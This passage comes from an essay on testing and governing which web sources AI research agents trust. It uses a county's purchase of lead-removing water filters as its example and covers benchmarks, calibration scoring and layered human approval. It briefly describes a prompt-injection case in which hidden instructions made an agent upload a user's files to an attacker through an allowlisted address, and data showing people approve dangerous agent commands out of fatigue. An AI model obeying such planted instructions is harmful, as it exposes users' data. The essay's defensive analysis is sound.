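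*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on questions that people had asked chatbots. Depending on the model and the type of question, 63 to 77 per cent of the rated sites retrieved had high credibility scores from Media Bias/Fact Check. GPT-5.4 had the highest share on factual questions, but turning search on barely changed its accuracy (from 0.890 to 0.896 on a scale from 0 to 1). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the lowest share and gained most, from 0.867 to 0.916. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.878 to 0.852. Results from three models are weak evidence of any general pattern, but they are a good reason to check an agent's answers and not just the ratings of its sources.

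*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored 3,996 pages from 12 systems on eight qualities, including factual accuracy, freshness, the author's accountability and a clear layout. GPT-5 came first. A language model did the scoring. The researchers tuned it and checked it against human grades on the same 45 pages, so its agreement with people may be overstated. One of the researchers works for GenseeAI, whose search tool came third.

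All three tests judge a page partly or wholly by its type, reputation or appearance. An engineer's blog post about a cracked Brand X cartridge would count against an agent in *Verified Misguidance*, even if it were the only accurate account. The promotional review could score well for layout in *SourceBench*. GPT-5 came out ahead on its choice of sources in both of these tests, but had a source discernment of 0.03 in Learn2Discern. These results are compatible because a search system can supply reputable pages to a model that would have relied on disreputable ones just as readily. The county would discover this only when the search system stopped finding reputable pages.

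Tests that plant misleading evidence come closer to measuring belief. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave false documents to agents that write long research reports, and counted a failure only if the finished report endorsed the false conclusion. How authoritative the source looked and how it was presented made a substantial difference, but adding more documents after the first made little. *DRNOISE* (2026) found that such agents do not consistently look up the underlying records when a page offers an attractive direct answer. According to a survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no benchmark yet follows the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source.

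### Building sources with a known reliability

Testers should add their own sites to a stored copy of the web and set how often each site is right on each topic. One site might be correct on 90 per cent of certificates but only 60 per cent of prices. Some accurate sites should be obscure and plainly designed, and some inaccurate ones should look famous and professional. The testers should ask the agent some questions it can answer from memory and others about new or invented products, since its judgment may fail only on unfamiliar subjects.

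The false claims have to be plausible. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches a wrong answer they were already likely to give. A test that doubles or triples the true figure, as Learn2Discern does, may miss the errors most likely to mislead a model. For the question about lead, a more plausible false page would cite a real certificate that covers only chlorine taste.

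A test should give each agent the same sites under three conditions. In the first, the agent reads a statement of each site's accuracy on the topic. In the second, it sees each site's past claims beside the correct answers. In the third, it has only the pages and its own searches. An agent that does well with the accuracy figures but badly when it has to search has trouble estimating reliability. If it does badly even with the figures, it has trouble applying them, and better ratings won't help.

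The tester can calculate the right level of confidence in advance. The following cases assume a yes-or-no question with even odds at the start, and sources that err equally often in either direction:

| What the agent reads | Correct confidence in the claim | Mistake that the case reveals |
|---|---|---|
| An obscure site, right 90% of the time, makes the claim | 90% | Dismissing a site because it is unfamiliar |
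| A famous site, right 60% of the time, makes the claim | 60% | Treating fame as reliability |
| The famous site and two copies of its page make the claim | 60% | Counting copies as confirmation |
| Three independent sites, each right 60% of the time, make the claim | 77% | Dismissing real agreement |
| The obscure site makes the claim and the famous one denies it | 86% | Letting fame outweigh a better record |
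| The obscure site makes a claim on a topic where it is right 60% of the time | 60% | Carrying trust over to another topic |

The cases with copies need matching cases with independent sources, because an agent could otherwise pass by ignoring all agreement. *LaunderBench* (2026) includes both kinds. In some cases every page traces back to one origin, sometimes through chains of citations that look separate, while in others at least two independent records support the claim. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) shows why the control matters. Removing duplicate news reports made Llama 3.2 much better at resisting copied lies, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points, because repetition had made it more likely to accept those too.

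Sources on the web often overlap without being exact copies, so the test should also include partly dependent sources. For example, two reviewers might test different samples of a filter with the same faulty instrument. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) uses four levels of dependence between reports and calculates the exact correct probability for each.

The test should also measure how firmly an agent holds its opinion of a source. The formula above gives an estimate of 75 per cent both for a site that has been right 2 times out of 2 and for one that has been right 29 times out of 38. One more mistake should lower the first estimate to 60 per cent but the second only to 73. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the results of 64 coin tosses, either toss by toss or as a total. The models should have held the resulting belief equally firmly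 either way, but often didn't. An agent that keeps only a summary of a site's record could therefore react differently to the site's next mistake from one that keeps the full list.

### Scoring confidence

An agent that must answer only "true" or "false" can't show that it trusts one source slightly more than another. The test should therefore ask for a probability and score it with the Brier score, which is the average of

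(p − o)²

where p is the probability the agent gave to a claim, and o is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. A perfect score is 0, and the worst is 1. An agent that always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

The score rewards honesty. If claims from a source are true with probability q and the agent always states p, its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The agent can't change the last term, which reflects the source's unreliability, but it can reduce the first term to zero by stating p = q, which is exactly calibrated trust. The residents' forum is right 60 per cent of the time. An agent that gives its claims a probability of 60 per cent scores 0.24 on average. One that gives them 90 per cent scores 0.33, which is worse than saying 50 per cent every time. Too little trust also worsens the score. If a database is right 98 per cent of the time, an agent that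 gives its claims only 60 per cent scores 0.16, when it could have scored 0.02.

Getting a meaningful probability from a model takes care. Jhang notes that models asked for a single figure tend to answer close to 0 or 100 per cent, and found that they did so less when they listed five estimates with weights. Checking whether a model gives the same answer many times is no substitute. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, the model's accuracy on those questions fell to 33.8 per cent.

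The Brier score penalizes too much and too little trust alike, so it doesn't show which fault an agent has. For each group of sources, the tester should also compare the agent's average confidence in the claims with the share that were true. The agent is too trusting if its confidence is higher than that share, and too suspicious if it is lower. An agent could trust famous sites too much and obscure ones too little, and the two errors would cancel out in an overall average.

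### Penalising credulity and false rejection

Eventually the agent has to act, and its mistakes then have different costs. Suppose accepting a false claim that a filter removes lead costs 4 points, and rejecting a true one costs 1. The agent should accept a claim only if it is at least 4/(4 + 1) = 80 per cent confident. Out of 50 true and 50 false claims:

| Agent | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | Total cost |
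|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 50 | 200 |
| Rejects everything | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Credulous | 1 | 12 | 49 |
| Discerning | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The credulous agent gets 87 out of 100 answers right, but its total cost is hardly better than that of an agent that believes nothing. The table also shows why a test should include true claims and publish the score for rejecting everything. An agent that rejects everything would have had a perfect result on SearchGEO. Another organisation may face different costs, so the tester should report both error rates along with the total cost. To measure a false rejection rate of about 10 per cent to within 5 points, the tester needs roughly 140 true claims for each group of sources.

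The final round should test the whole product, with its own search tool, memory and instructions, and end in an action such as a purchase order. Testers should keep the sites secret and replace them regularly, or developers may train their models on the answers. They should also make a reliable site become unreliable partway through the test. Suppose the obscure site gets its first 40 claims right, then changes hands and gets 5 of the next 10 wrong. An agent that weighs the whole record equally would put the site's accuracy at 90 per cent, although the new owner is right only half the time. The tester can count how many of the new owner's false claims the agent accepts before it stops relying on the site.

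## How should the power to approve sources be divided?

A test may reveal that a site has become unreliable, but somebody then needs the authority to remove it. Six candidates could hold that authority over the county's agent. (Publishers can withhold their own pages, but they are in no position to judge whether those pages deserve trust.) Five criteria matter most:

- knowledge of the subject: whether the approver can tell if a source is right about the question at hand;
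- conflict of interest: what the approver might gain from a wrong decision;
- speed: how soon the approver can decide once a need arises;
- accountability: whether people harmed by a decision can find out who made it and demand an answer;
- reversal: how easily someone who disagrees can contest the decision and get it changed.

| Approver | Knowledge of the subject | Conflict of interest | Speed | Accountability | Reversal |
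|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Broad, but thin on local matters | Serious | Fast for its own changes, slow for one customer's | Weak | Hard |
| Deploying organisation | Good in its own field | Moderate | Hours or days | Good for a public body, weaker for a company | Easy for staff, hard for publishers |
| User | Knows the task, often not the subject | Small | Immediate | Weak | Easy for the user, hard for others |
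| Rating body | Good on news, poor on specialist sources | Moderate | Slow for unrated sites | Moderate | Varies by body |
| State | Good where it has technical agencies | Severe when the subject is the state | Very slow | Depends on courts and elections | Formal and slow, sometimes unsafe |
| Agent | Broad, but poor at telling good sites from bad | No income, but learned preferences | Seconds | None of its own | Easy if there is a record |

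A developer can see which pages its agents open for many customers, so it may spot an impostor site before any county does, but it knows much less about one county's pipes. It may have paid for some sources and own others, and outsiders can seldom see or challenge its choices. It can change overnight what every agent reads, but a county that wants one site restored has to wait its turn. Einarsson and colleagues note that people dispute whether an AI provider should judge trustworthiness at all, because scrutinising sources "shades into editorial control". They mention the lighter alternative of letting users limit the domains used to answer a question.

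The county office employs engineers who know which streets still have lead pipes, and it can change its own settings within a day. But it also has a conflict of interest that is easy to overlook. Residents use the forum to complain about brown water, so an official could remove the forum as "unreliable" to avoid embarrassment. Staff could ask the administrator to restore it, and residents could complain to their elected councillors, which customers of a private company can't do. A publisher may never learn that the office has excluded it.

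The staff member who asked about filters knows what she needs the answer for, and she can decide at once. But she may know nothing about laboratory tests, and if she is in a hurry she mainly wants to finish. She can easily undo her choice, but the residents who read her leaflet can't tell that she relied on a marketer's page. Many users would probably never touch the settings. KGI's *Comments on CMA Proposed Conduct Requirements for Google Search* (2026), from a research institute at Georgetown University, cites an analysis of European rules that made Google offer people a choice of search engine and browser. The market shares of Google Search and Chrome fell by less than 2 per cent, and choosing a search engine is much easier than choosing a laboratory.

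A rating body applies one procedure to thousands of outlets, but it usually specialises in news and may never have examined a certification database. It depends on customers for its income, which an aggrieved outlet can put at risk, as NewsGuard's dispute with the FTC shows. If it publishes its criteria, critics can hold it to them. Whether they can get a rating changed depends on the body. Wikipedia's editors reopen decisions in public, while the owner of Media Bias/Fact Check makes the final decision on its ratings. Someone must also decide which rating bodies to recognise. *The future of fact checking in the algorithmic society* describes how rival networks now challenge the International Fact-Checking Network, which exists to give fact-checkers legitimacy.

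States employ some of the best specialists on drinking water, but they also have the most to gain from hiding their own failures. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) finds that authoritarian states are increasingly appropriating fact-checking. Even a well-run state is slow. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having special market power in search in October 2025. It consulted on fair ranking rules in January 2026 and imposed them in June, and they take effect in December, 14 months after the designation (CMA, *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*, 2026). A court can overturn a state's decision, but that takes even longer, and in some countries the complainant would be in danger.

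The agent decides in seconds and has read more widely than any official, but models in Learn2Discern hardly distinguished good sites from bad. It earns nothing from Brand X, although it may have learned to favour certain shops, as Song and colleagues found. Nobody can sue or dismiss it, so a person or organisation has to answer for what it picks. People can easily overrule its choices if they are recorded. Khan and colleagues call for ways for users to see and control the preferences that guide agents.

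The fastest approvers in this comparison are also the hardest to hold accountable. That is a reason to let them make small, reversible decisions and to reserve broad, lasting ones for approvers who must explain their choices.

### Three published positions

Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research focus on making the agent itself a trustworthy source of knowledge. They want agents to be competent, and would have experts test this before wide deployment and keep testing it as facts change. They also want agents to be falsifiable, meaning that an agent can explain on request how it reached a conclusion, how it vetted and weighed the evidence, and what would change that conclusion. Finally, they want agents to have good habits, such as admitting the limits of their knowledge.

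Public stakeholders, not developers, would decide how much factual error rules out autonomous use in fields such as medicine and law. Libraries, universities and heritage organisations would maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of material that people have vetted. An agent would get only the access its task requires, and a person would have to approve any further access.

One objection is that whoever sets the pass mark or chooses the sanctuary's contents becomes a gatekeeper, with the same biases as any other. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that common standards are in tension with avoiding paternalism, and that standards of evidence differ between cultures. They reply that the rules should come from broad participation and stay open to revision, and that users could choose among models with different philosophies in a "marketplace of epistemic models", clearly labelled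 and independently tested. This reply works well for pass marks on checkable questions, since a tester can compare an agent's claims about filters with laboratory results, but less well for a collection on a disputed war, because participants would disagree about what to include.

They also concede that the system of credentials and records would have large gaps if a major developer opted out, and that a perfect record of who produced a statement doesn't make the statement true. An agent with impeccable credentials could still repeat the claim about Brand X.

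In *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, the philosopher Williams (2026) argues against any central authority, human or artificial. His main argument is that anyone who builds a system to filter out misinformation must reason in a circle. To know that the rejected items are misinformation, the builder must know that the selection process is reliable, which in turn requires knowing that the rejected items are misinformation. Deferring to expert consensus helps only a little, because the firmest consensus covers easy questions, such as whether the Sun is a star, and few political disputes depend on those.

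Williams prefers many human intermediaries, such as newspapers, podcasts and campaign groups, that criticise one another in public. AI would be one more fallible intermediary among them. He raises a strong objection to this, which he calls the symmetry problem. Bad intermediaries can copy whatever good ones do to win trust. He answers that there is usually no neutral way to tell them apart, and that pretending to have one is worse because it puts the favoured authority beyond correction.

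That answer is more convincing for political questions than for questions about water filters. A laboratory can measure the lead in filtered water, and this breaks the circle because the measurement doesn't depend on anyone's prior opinion of the source. Williams is also writing about citizens, who can go on arguing, whereas the county has to decide whether to place an order. His argument still gives the county a reason to keep sources that criticise one another on its list, and to let outsiders criticise the list.

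Klonick and DiResta have a more modest aim. They want people outside AI companies to be able to inspect and contest the selection of sources, though they offer no formal programme. They complain that AI products have no "ingredient label", and they contrast this with Wikipedia's public editing record. According to Press Gazette's *AI chatbots answers cite narrow range of top newsbrands*, the British think tank IPPR wants similar, standardised "nutrition labels" on AI news to tell users how a system selects sources, along with more active choice for users.

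Labels can work even if few people read them. Europe's experience with choice screens suggests that few people may, but others can act on the information. An analytics company noticed when ChatGPT stopped citing Reddit, and a public log would let journalists, researchers and publishers find such changes without weeks of guesswork. Publishing a log of the sources a system has used would also reveal less to spammers than publishing its ranking formula would. But a company could still publish everything and ignore every complaint, so disclosure needs to be paired with a right of appeal.

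### Asking a person about each source

The county could instead have its agent ask someone for permission before opening any new source. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests. That rate alone doesn't prove that they were careless, because nearly all the requests may have been harmless.

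An experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is better evidence. In a practice environment, 1,053 paid testers each received one request, partway through a session, to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for that check, and people doing real work may be more careful than testers who had no files of their own to lose. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect if people tire of being asked.

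Neither result measures how well people approve sources. They could do even worse at that, because a dangerous command is visible on the screen, while a request to open a review site may show only an address. But reading a false page usually does no damage until the agent acts on it, which leaves time to catch the mistake. The 89 per cent doesn't apply to sources either, because software can't recognise a false claim about lead the way it recognises a command to delete files.

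A person asked to approve sources is likely to give more thought to one short list for the task than to 50 separate pages. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Many of them may simply have wanted the work done differently, but they were evidently reading the plans. The choice of person matters too. Anthropic thinks administrators should set a fixed boundary where approving an exception takes expertise that the typical user lacks. In the county's case, a water engineer should decide about laboratories, because the member of staff who wants the leaflet finished can't judge them.

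### A layered arrangement

The county can combine these ideas by dividing approval into layers. The outermost layer is a limit that neither staff nor the agent can override. The administrator sets it, perhaps starting from the developer's blocklist, and software outside the model enforces it. It should exclude sites that impersonate others or hide instructions to agents. It should leave accuracy to the next layer, because each layer that judges accuracy wrongly rejects more sound sources. If three layers each wrongly reject 5 per cent of sound sources, and their mistakes are independent, the agent loses about 14 per cent of those sources.

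Inside that limit, the water engineer writes a short list for questions about filters. She needs something finer than "allowed" and "blocked", and *SAFE-Mem* (2026), a design for agents' memory, offers a model. It gives each stored item a level and releases the item only for uses that its level reaches. An agent may report a claim from a web page, for instance, but may not adopt it as the user's own preference. *SAFE-Mem* uses levels to track authority, which is different from accuracy, but the county can borrow the rule that

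level of the source ≥ level that the use requires

with level 1 for mentioning a claim and saying where it came from, level 2 for giving advice, and level 3 for buying something.

| Source | Approved topic | Highest use | Approval lapses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government page | What lead does to health | 2 (advice) | 12 months |
| Certification database | What each filter removes | 3 (buying) | 6 months |
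| Residents' forum | Faults and local water problems | 1 (mention) | 6 months |
| Brand X website | Cartridge sizes | 3 (buying) | 6 months |

The list excludes the promotional review and includes the Brand X website only for a subject on which the company has no reason to lie. An ordinary allowlist can't enforce limits on topic or level, so a second program or a person must check the sources behind an answer against this table before the agent sends advice or an order.

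### A request to read an unlisted report

A member of staff now asks the agent whether to buy 400 Brand X filters. The database still lists no lead certificate for the model, but the agent's search results include an extract from a report by a laboratory that isn't on the list. In the extract, the laboratory reports that the filter removed nearly all the lead in a test. The agent might miss a good filter if it has to ignore the extract, or buy a useless one if it can use the extract freely.

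The agent therefore sends the engineer a request. In it, the agent identifies the report, the question and the decision that depends on the answer, explains why the listed sources don't settle the question, and describes what it has found about the laboratory's owner and funding. The engineer can refuse, admit the report at one of the three levels for this question only, or add the laboratory to the list.

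Her permission should cover only one document, because an agent may also be able to send data to an approved address. Anthropic describes how an outsider showed that hidden instructions could make its Cowork agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account. The upload went through Anthropic's own address, which the allowlist had to permit. The county's software should fetch the report and give the agent the text, without letting the agent send anything to the laboratory's site.

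The engineer reads the report and finds that Brand X paid for the test and chose the cartridges. Suppose she would have given an uncertified filter a 10 per cent chance of removing lead, and that a filter that works passes such a test 90 per cent of the time. A company that picks its best cartridges, or publishes only its best result, might get a pass for a useless filter 20 per cent of the time. The chance that this filter works is then

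0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 33%

If an independent laboratory had bought the cartridges in a shop and passed useless filters only 2 per cent of the time, the figure would be 83 per cent. That is just above the earlier 80 per cent threshold for accepting a claim about lead, so the independent report would justify the order. The sponsored report falls well short of the threshold.

She admits the report at level 1. The agent may tell staff that a laboratory paid by Brand X reports good results for lead, but it can't recommend or order the filter on that basis. It proposes a certified competing filter instead, and the engineer asks an independent laboratory to test Brand X. If two sources of equal standing had contradicted each other, the agent would have marked both claims as contested and reported the disagreement, under another of *SAFE-Mem*'s rules.

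The reviewer's decision has to be recorded where the agent will find it. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which discusses manufacturers of heating and cooling equipment, warns that a reviewer's correction often stays in an email that the agent never sees, so the agent repeats the mistake. The paper recommends that agents attach evidence to each proposal, that a human steward be able to contest the proposal before it takes effect, and that a record show who decided and how the steward intervened.

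### Records, expiry and appeals

The county also needs a record of everything the agent read, including search extracts and notes from earlier tasks. *ContextNest* (2026) argues that "retrieval is not governance", because a system can find a relevant document without anyone knowing whether it is approved, current or unaltered. It proposes storing versioned documents so that an auditor can reconstruct what text an agent had at a given moment. The county would need to keep the text of the laboratory report as it stood that day, along with its address, the level the engineer gave it and the answers that relied on it. This record would also reveal what staff and residents asked about their health, so the county should limit who can see it and how long it is kept.

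Approvals need expiry dates because sources change after someone has checked them. Grokipedia, for example, had more than 13,000 suggested corrections waiting after its updates stopped, according to Klonick and DiResta. Anthropic similarly warns that online tools can start behaving differently at any time after a customer approves them. An expiry date is a crude safeguard, so a change of owner should also trigger a review. When an approval lapses, the source should drop to level 1 rather than be removed, because otherwise a missed reminder could leave the agent without the certification database. Notes based on the lapsed source should drop to level 1 too. The expiry dates should be spread over the year, because if all the approvals lapsed on the same day, the engineer would probably renew them without looking, for the same reason that testers approved dangerous commands.

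Excluded sources should be able to appeal, and Britain's rules for Google are one example of how this can work. The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* covers Google's ordinary results and its AI summaries. When ranking pages, Google must not consider whether a publisher advertises with it, has a contract with it or has kept its content out of Google's AI features. Google must give 30 business days' notice of changes that publishers could respond to, and 15 business days' notice of other significant changes that it can explain. Publishers can ask Google to reconsider a penalty that its staff imposed manually, and publishers that staff have removed entirely from the index can use a separate dispute process. If at least 50 publishers complain about a change within 30 business days, Google must report the complaints to the CMA.

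These rules aim to protect publishers from unfair treatment, not readers from false pages. Several respondents to the consultation wanted outsiders to be able to verify that Google's criteria are objective, but the CMA decided that the word "objective" was clear enough without a definition. The rules also apply only to Google, so they don't help a publisher that disappears from ChatGPT's answers.

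A county can manage a smaller version. It publishes its list with a reason for each entry, since the people who run a source can't appeal an exclusion they don't know about, and someone other than the engineer hears the appeals. The forum's moderator might show that the forum's reports of brown water have usually proved right, and win it a higher level for that topic. Brand X can appeal too, and the county can tell the company that a certificate for lead would change the decision. The county could refuse a second appeal that contains no new evidence, to keep marketers from overwhelming the office.

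### Checking the approvers later

An auditor who reports to someone other than the engineer should examine a random sample of decisions. The sample should include refusals, because refusing a sound source leaves no trace in the agent's answers, while admitting a misleading one tends to cause visible problems. If the auditor checks 60 refused sources and finds that ten were sound, the list is too strict. If none was sound, probably fewer than 5 per cent of all refusals were wrong.

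Suppose the independent laboratory finds six months later that the Brand X filter does remove lead. The record shows which answers treated the claim as unproven, so the county can correct them. The refusal to buy was a false rejection, but that doesn't make it a bad decision, because the engineer had put the chance that the filter worked at one in three. The auditor should collect all the filters the engineer gave about a one-in-three chance. If roughly a third later pass, her judgment was well calibrated. If most pass, she has been too suspicious of sponsored tests, and the county should change how it weighs them.
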